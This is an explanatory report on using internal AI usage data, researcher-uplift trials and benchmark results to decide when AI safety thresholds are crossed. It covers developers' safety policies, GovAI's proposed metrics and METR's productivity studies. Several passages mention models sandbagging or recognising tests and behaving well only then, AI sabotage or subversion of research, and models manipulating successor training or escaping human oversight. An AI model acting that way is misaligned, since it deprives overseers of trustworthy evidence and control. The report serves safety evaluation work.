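# Using deployment and internal usage data to trigger AI safety thresholds

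## Safety thresholds and why benchmark scores no longer settle them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people, and lists the safeguards it will put in place once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers have mostly used tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The strongest models now pass many of those tests, so developers and regulators are turning to data from real use: how much faster a laboratory's own researchers work with AI, how often AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) finish real jobs, and how widely people and businesses adopt a model. A usage trigger is a rule that requires safeguards, or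 a review, when such a measure passes a set level.

### From a test score to a safeguard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's core as "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a given level of ability, the company should adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It numbered these sets as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic activated for the relevant models in May 2025, mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons. Its safeguards include classifiers that scan a model's inputs and outputs to block dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Governments have since begun to require such frameworks through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act.

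Developers use tests to check whether the "if" condition has been met. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run the same way on each model. For a threshold, they choose tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, and set a cutoff score. If a model scores below the cutoff, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability and keeps the existing safeguards. A score above the cutoff is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because the tasks are easier than the dangerous activity itself. A model can pass all of them and still be unable to do real damage.

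Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. When a new model is weaker than an existing one, the developer can base much of its safety argument on a comparison like this. A model at the frontier has no stronger model to be compared with, so the developer has to rely on the threshold.

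Anthropic found its pre-set safety thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gives biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. This protects against risks from its own model, but the company concedes that it gives other developers and governments little reason to act.

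### How benchmarks fail as triggers

The most familiar failure is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart by their scores and those scores are near the highest level observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the expected random error in the gap between them. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its expected error. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

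That count depends heavily on the error formula. The usual formula divides by the number of test items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the top five models score between 91% and 95% on a 400-item test, their formula gives a saturation index of about 0.78, while the usual one gives less than 0.01. When they checked the effect of switching formulas, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class. The ranking is therefore better evidence than the headline figure of "nearly half". Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. Keeping test items private made no visible difference, though the sample included only four private benchmarks.

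Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, but it is a problem for a threshold because a model just past the line and a model far past it get the same score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives an example. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate AI research. On one internal suite of machine-learning tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on almost every task. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 rule-out line for matching an entry-level researcher, which rested on the suite designer's judgement. On a third test, which measures how much a model can speed up low-level code, it reached a 427-fold speedup, above the 300-fold line that represented 40 hours of expert work.

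Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated evaluations, that these no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and that the company would probably stop using them. It still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, based primarily on a survey of 16 staff. In a note on its policy page the same month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

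METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case and found the evidence inadequate. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own later test results and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. The absence of such reports is already a crude form of evidence from use.

METR's best-known measure has reached the same ceiling. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, that point lies beyond the range of the tasks and the estimate becomes guesswork. METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January.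 In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called that suite "nearly saturated", and since May it has marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

Contamination is a different problem. When test material gets into a model's training data, the score partly measures memory. Tests of AI research are especially prone to this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that realistic tests of this work need real codebases and records of past experiments. Companies keep some of this material private, and the rest is public and may end up in training data. METR (2026) checked its own suite by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of it. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR traced the fall to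 high scores on one public set of research tasks and thought those scores looked legitimate. An outsider who saw only the horizons with and without the public tasks could not have known whether the high scores came from skill or memory.

A benchmark can also mislead when a model still has room to improve on it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was the only test in Anthropic's February table on which Opus 4.6 had obvious room to improve; the model solved about 21 of 45 hard problems. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often fail in this benchmark reject correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect exposure to the underlying code during training. Faulty marking lowers scores and contamination raises them, so the room left on the test may be a poor guide to the model's ability.

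Even a clean, difficult test can mismeasure a model if its tasks are unlike real work. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Most jobs depend on other people, long familiarity with a project, and standards that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting a research direction, both of which are necessary to fully automate AI research.

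Training widens this gap. Developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to work that a program can mark. Benchmark designers favour the same kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speedup in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed none. A trigger based on checkable tasks may therefore go off early, in response to progress that has not reached other kinds of work.

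Test results can also err in the opposite direction and understate the danger if a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's February report called this the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, which look for harmful goals, because a model that can identify a test may behave well only during the test. The company suppressed activity inside the model that might lead it to believe it was being tested, and copied the instructions and tools of its real coding product into many of its scenarios. It also relied heavily on observations from early real use. In tests of ability, a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Anthropic thought this was unlikely in mathematics and software, where it had trained the model to do well, but harder to rule out in tests of sabotage.

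### Frontier tests at the end of 2026

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, according to a news story carried by Webull. The company still judged its models to be below the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than before.

Evaluators have responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that certain abilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that call for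 judgement. It adds that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The best models still fail some tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that spans eleven fields, including AI self-improvement, and the top model scored 12%. Harder tests solve the problem of saturation for a while, but they don't supply a threshold. Somebody still has to decide which GDPx score would mean that a model is dangerous, and the benchmark covers fields chosen for their commercial value. The supply of good tests is also uncertain. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) observes that developers have much clearer methods for raising scores than anyone has for making meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

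### What real use can show

Evidence from use avoids some of these problems because nobody has to invent the tasks. It comes in three main kinds, which differ in how directly they reflect the ability that a threshold is about.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output, compared with working without it. A benchmark can show that a model writes correct code, but not that the code helps the researcher. The time saved on writing may be lost to checking and repair, or the researcher may have been waiting for an experiment to finish anyway. One researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but uplift also includes tasks badly chosen for AI.

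The production success rate is the share of real tasks given to agents that the agents complete, as judged by people, tests or another model. A task that an engineer wrote this morning is unlikely to be in the training data, and it includes the complications of the project around it. Real work also gives the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. New tasks keep arriving, but people hand over harder ones as models improve, so the rate can stay flat while ability rises. Any record of the rate therefore has to include the size and difficulty of the delegated tasks, which Toner and colleagues rank among the most valuable things to track.

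Economic uptake is the adoption of a model, measured in users, business customers, revenue or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It covers trades that have no benchmark, and it reflects the judgment of customers spending their own money. It also roughly indicates how many people a harmful ability could reach. But it is only loosely connected to any one ability, because sales also depend on price and marketing.

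### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event of concern, and a lagging indicator changes only once the event is under way. The difference matters for a trigger because safeguards take time to build. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as potentially leading, since models have an ability before people adopt it, and data on AI use inside companies as lagging. Hiring data, for example, can be slow to change. If AI took over research quickly, a lab might sideline its human researchers well before its hiring and firing changed.

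Whether a measure leads or lags also depends on the event it is compared with. All usage data lag behind the moment when a model gains an ability. But labs often use new models internally before releasing them, so internal data can still give warning of what the public is about to receive. If the feared event is a speedup of AI research itself, uplift starts to change only as the speedup begins. Economic uptake could come later still. The workshop's participants thought research might accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. Benchmarks also stop giving early warning once they saturate, because a score at its ceiling cannot rise further.

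Real-use data can be as ambiguous as test scores. METR had extensive access to evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reported that much of the evidence later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. The redactions removed most of what METR had found most informative. Toner and colleagues likewise warn that new data may not settle the dispute over how far automation will go, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

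Usage data could replace benchmarks in a safety framework, so that passing a set figure for uplift or adoption triggers safeguards without any test. It could add to benchmarks, as evidence for the developer to weigh. Or it could only prompt a review, with the decision left to the reviewers. The role a figure is suited to depends on how closely it tracks the dangerous ability, how early it changes, and whether anyone outside the lab can check it.

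## What current safety policies and proposals would measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they would not all measure the same thing. A developer can define such a threshold by what a model can do, how much human labour it replaces, or how fast research moves. Tests may be enough to judge what a model can do, but judging the other two requires data from the lab itself.

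### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its central table, headed "Capability or usage threshold", has four entries. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI (systems with goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

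The research threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which is probably among current models' strengths and is easier to assess than the other fields. Faster AI research could also lead very quickly to the other dangers in the table.

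Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The simpler condition is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would still qualify. The condition can be met whether or not Anthropic has cut staff, but a model that could replace only nine in ten researchers would not meet it.

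The alternative is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, compared with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

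This condition measures an outcome, although the word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company determined it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### What a doubled rate of progress means

Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress means a lab makes as much progress in one year as it would in two years at the baseline rate. In the footnote's example, a lab triples both its compute (computing power) and the efficiency of its algorithms in a baseline year. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times as much compute with the old methods. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a lab progressing at double the rate achieves an 81-fold effective scaleup in one year.

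The figure is 81, not 18, because the improvements multiply. If the baseline factor is g per year, the rate of progress is log g. Twice that rate is 2 log g = log(g²), so doubling the rate squares the yearly factor. An 18-fold improvement in a year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, defined the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of capability progress or the productivity of researchers, and in version 3.1 it chose capability progress. It reasoned that researchers' work is an input, and doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

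The numbers in the footnote show how much the two readings can differ. Suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, so efficiency improves ninefold in a year while compute still grows threefold. The effective scaleup is 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half times the baseline rate. To reach 81, twice the baseline rate, without faster compute growth, the lab would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three times the usual rate of algorithmic progress. Doubling every researcher's output might not even double algorithmic progress, since experiments may have to wait for compute.

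Researcher uplift alone therefore cannot show that a lab has crossed this line. It is useful for explaining what caused a speedup that the lab has measured another way.

### How the wording has changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had only one baseline, the rate of progress the company would expect without significant AI contributions. Nobody can observe that rate, and it can fall. Suppose a lab's effective scaleup was ninefold a year before AI contributed much. Research then gets harder, so the lab would manage only threefold a year without AI but still manages ninefold with it. Since 9 = 3², the lab is moving at twice the rate it would reach without AI, though no faster than before. Under version 3.1, this could count as a doubling. Under version 3.4 it does not, because the lab must also double its fastest earlier rate, which would take an 81-fold scaleup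 in one year.

Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace. It argues that if gains from AI keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect steady progress rather than acceleration. Version 3.4 also requires further acceleration to seem likely, while version 3.1 required only that it be possible.

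Under the narrower wording, AI could do most of a lab's research without meeting the acceleration condition, as long as the overall pace of progress stayed steady. A regulator who worries about speed and also about people losing oversight of research would need a separate trigger for the second concern.

The policy used to depend much more on tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined its two research thresholds as abilities, one to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher and the other to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

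Version 3.4 has no such test for research and no such default, so Anthropic has to determine that one of the conditions holds. The new wording describes the danger more directly, but outsiders have less to check. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. They include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and other problems. The logs would also hold much of the evidence for judging whether a lab has reached the threshold, so a lab has good reason to build them beforehand. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in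 certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High-level model before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The difference matters for AI research because a lab can speed up its own work with a model it never releases.

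OpenAI's framework calls this danger self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording in its survey of safety frameworks. Of the thresholds now in force, this one comes closest to measuring researcher uplift. But OpenAI defines it by a kind of assistant rather than a number, and a good engineer adds much more to some projects than to others. The 2024 baseline also becomes harder to reconstruct as fewer researchers work the way they did then.

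The Critical level includes a lagging indicator, which is met when progress between model generations runs at five times the usual speed for several months. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this would happen too late, after about three years of ordinary progress had accumulated. The estimate depends on what "several months" means. At that speed, seven months of research would produce 35 months of ordinary progress, but three months would produce only 15. The essay criticizes OpenAI for defining neither the period nor a "generational improvement". It also objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5.

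These objections are sound, but the essay would replace an undefined measure with one that nobody can yet take reliably at the length it requires. It would halt development once an independent body judged that METR's 50% time horizon had passed two months, which is more than 300 working hours. METR already marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

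Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and some of them cover machine learning research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of version 3.0, from 2025, Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The word "could" means that this threshold depends on a model's ability. That suits a safeguard against theft, because a thief could use the model for research even if the lab never had.

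The table groups these thresholds by what they measure and lists the evidence that would help judge each one. The AI-led share is the fraction of a lab's research and development work led by AI rather than a person.

| Threshold | What it measures | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Labour replaced | AI-led share, and how often people still have to step in |
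| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Outcome | Rate of capability progress, with researcher uplift as evidence of the cause |
| OpenAI, High | Labour added | Researcher uplift compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Outcome | Time between comparable generations of models |
| Google DeepMind, machine learning research | Ability | Tests, with researcher uplift as indirect evidence |

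### Which dangers leave traces in ordinary use

Automated AI research is well suited to usage triggers because it happens on the lab's own computers as part of ordinary work. Each task a researcher gives an agent can leave a record. The evidence also builds up while people still do some of the research, so a lab can learn from it before the event it fears. For other fields on Anthropic's list, such as energy and robotics, customers would hold most of the evidence.

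Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on usage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A benchmark cannot measure reliance and access, because they depend on how an organisation uses a model. The same model might pose little risk of this kind when drafting emails but a serious risk when helping to train its successor.

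Models still need to be tested for the ability to deceive, because a successful deception may leave nothing suspicious in the usage records. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where models could manipulate both the training of later models and the evidence about their safety. Usage data would be part of that evidence. Chan and colleagues note that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

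Usage data is a poor trigger for weapons thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The most direct evidence in usage data would be a person making and using such a weapon with the AI's help, and by then safeguards would be too late.

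A lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety because serious attempts are rare, attackers hide their purpose, and the developer's filters may block the conversations that would reveal how much a model can help. Records of blocked requests can show what people are trying to do and how well the filters work, but not how useful an unfiltered answer would have been.

Usage data could be slightly more informative about the threshold for novel weapons. Since a revision in May 2026, this threshold has covered models that could replace scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of these specialists. If vaccine developers stopped needing these specialists, that would suggest a model had gained some of the relevant expertise. But the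 threshold covers every step from designing an agent to spreading it, and legitimate work does not include the last steps.

Cyberattacks fall between these cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI had earlier said that it could not rule out this level, citing test results and expert assessments. Evidence from use could add to tests here, because defenders also search for flaws and try to exploit them. A small group of authorised testers could show what a model can do on real systems before criminals have access to it.

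Usage data could supplement the main threshold. In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. For AI research, a lab could base these thresholds on how its own work is changing.

### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, suggest fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether human oversight is keeping up. The metrics fall into four groups.

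Five of the fourteen metrics are experimental. They cover scores on AI research tests, comparisons between AI and human teams, trials of whether oversight systems catch an AI instructed to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and gains in compute efficiency. The other nine come from the lab's own operations, with two based on staff surveys, three on records of ongoing work, and four on facts about the organisation, such as its headcount and spending.

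The table gives the paper's ratings for the metrics that matter most for usage triggers. Feasibility is how easily a company could collect the data. Sensitivity is how much it might lose by sharing the data.

| Metric | What it could show | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Researcher uplift, as staff perceive it | High | Low |
| Researcher time allocation | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
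| Distribution of compute | More AI work inside the lab | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of research spending | Spending on compute growing relative to labour | High | Moderate |
| Compute efficiency improvements | Speed of AI progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Reliance on AI for choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
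| AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Whether human review keeps up | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Compute efficiency is the measure that comes closest to Anthropic's acceleration condition. It tracks how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach a given level of performance, so needing half as much counts as a twofold improvement. It does not show what caused the improvement, and some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A lab that only trained larger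 models could therefore see its measured efficiency rise without any new contribution from AI.

Time records measure labour more directly. A lab could use AI software to classify the activity on each researcher's screen, then report the average share of time spent on each kind of work. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from primary research to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. The records would miss thinking done away from the screen, and an hour of checking AI output may take more concentration than an hour of writing code.

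Compute and spending are easier for a lab to track because it already keeps the accounts. If the lab's internal AI use takes up a growing share of compute relative to serving customers, automation may be increasing. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary company growth. The capital share is the cost of research compute divided by all research spending. A lab that spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on other research costs has a capital share of 60%. If the price of compute rises by half and the lab buys the same amount, the share rises to 69% with no change in automation.

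Research headcount can grow even as AI automates research. AI that still needs human help can make each researcher more valuable, so a lab may keep hiring until it has automated nearly everything. A trigger based on a drop in research staff could therefore miss most of the automation.

Four of the metrics in the table suit Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI better than its research threshold: use in high-stakes decisions, permission lists, defects and subversion incidents. Permission lists are the easiest of these to collect, but they record only the official rules, and staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in important decisions is a greater concern if defects in AI-generated work are also rising.

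Some of the most informative data are also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues propose that governments confidentially collect figures on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute and capital share, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the fact that one company was far ahead of the rest.

The paper sets no cutoff for any metric, and choosing one would be difficult because progress may be far from proportional to automation. AI could take over almost every research task while people still set the overall direction, and that one human task could hold back the whole process. Automating it might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics. For example, a rise in the AI-led share from 95% to 100% could speed up progress more than the entire rise to 95% did.

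## Measuring how much AI speeds up developers: trials and staff surveys

An estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers would help to judge whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's research thresholds have been reached, but fewer and fewer people at these companies still work without AI to provide a comparison. A lab can run an experiment in which staff do some tasks without AI, or it can ask them to estimate how fast they would work without it.

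### How a randomised trial works

Developers who choose when to use AI will use it on the tasks where they expect it to help, so comparing those tasks with the rest mixes up the effect of AI with differences between the tasks. A randomised trial avoids this by choosing at random which tasks are done with AI. With enough tasks, the two groups are about equally hard, so any large difference in time is probably due to AI.

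Experimenters also have to decide what counts as output. Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (changes submitted for review). AI can raise all these counts without more work getting done, for instance by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three.

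Giving every developer the same task makes it easier to compare work done with and without AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and estimated that AI cut the time spent on one complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. But the task was not part of the engineers' own work, and the researchers warned that the result might not apply to other tools or later dates.

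Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, kept the real work and fixed it in advance. Each developer listed tasks that they already wanted to do on their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then put each task in one of two groups, "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The developers did the work, took it through the project's normal review and reported the hours. The measured effect is

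S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so S = −0.5 means that tasks took half as long. Surveys usually report a speed factor instead, which is 1 ÷ (1 + S). A 20% cut in time is therefore a speed of 1.25 times, and a 50% cut is a speed of 2 times.

### METR's 2025 trial

The AI tools in this trial are long out of date. The trial still matters because METR knows of no other that compared measured and self-reported gains for the same people on the same metric.

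Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks averaging two hours each. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. When they were allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which equates to working at 1.25 times their normal speed. Their actual speed was about 0.84 times normal. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

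These developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the hours the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is what a staff survey on uplift is meant to measure.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of the codebases also contributed to the slowdown. They warned against generalising the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have helped a great deal.

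Chance can affect the results of even a careful trial of this size. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder. These tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages, and 19% longer after the analysis adjusted for the difference in difficulty.

### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to speed factors of about 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

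METR regards these figures as unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were not submitting some tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI but twenty without. The whole list takes 20 hours with AI and 56 without, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the experimenters will find that AI makes no difference.

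Other problems made the data still harder to interpret. One developer finished none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran an agent in the background while doing other work had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so nobody can tell how much of the developers' reluctance came from better tools rather than lower pay.

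METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The more AI helps, the fewer developers will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as uplift approaches a level that might matter for a usage trigger.

METR has suggested several fixes. People might be more willing to follow the rules if trials were shorter and paid better. Using set tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would make the trials less realistic. Assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would also stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer keen AI users would join, and the estimate would be less precise because developers differ so much.

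Unlike METR, a lab can instruct its own staff to work without AI, but this would take a lot of their time. If AI makes people three times as fast, 100 tasks that would take 200 hours with AI take 600 hours without it. The lab could save staff time by giving a new model to a random half of its teams a few weeks before the rest. However, that would measure the gain over the previous model, and OpenAI's threshold requires a comparison with 2024. To estimate the gain since then, the lab would have to multiply the gains from a series of releases, which would also compound the errors.

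METR (2026) also estimated time savings without a control group. In this exploratory analysis, a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. The method costs little, and a lab could run it every week. But it relies on a model's estimates instead of a comparison group, and the transcripts cover only the work that people chose to give to AI.

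Few recent experiments have a comparison group. METR noted in May 2026 that most of the relevant experiments other than its own dated from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys came later, when the tools were much stronger. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but because the two date from different periods, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to survey respondents exaggerating.

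### Speed is not the same as value

Between February and April 2026, METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, asking how AI had changed the speed and value of their work (METR, 2026). The median estimate for speed was 3x. For value, METR asked three differently worded questions, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

Measures of speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, which is a speed factor of 3.9. But the person would never have spent 120 hours on that website, and the website may add little to the value of the week's work. For AI research, METR considers value the better measure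 because it is closer to what an employee contributes to progress.

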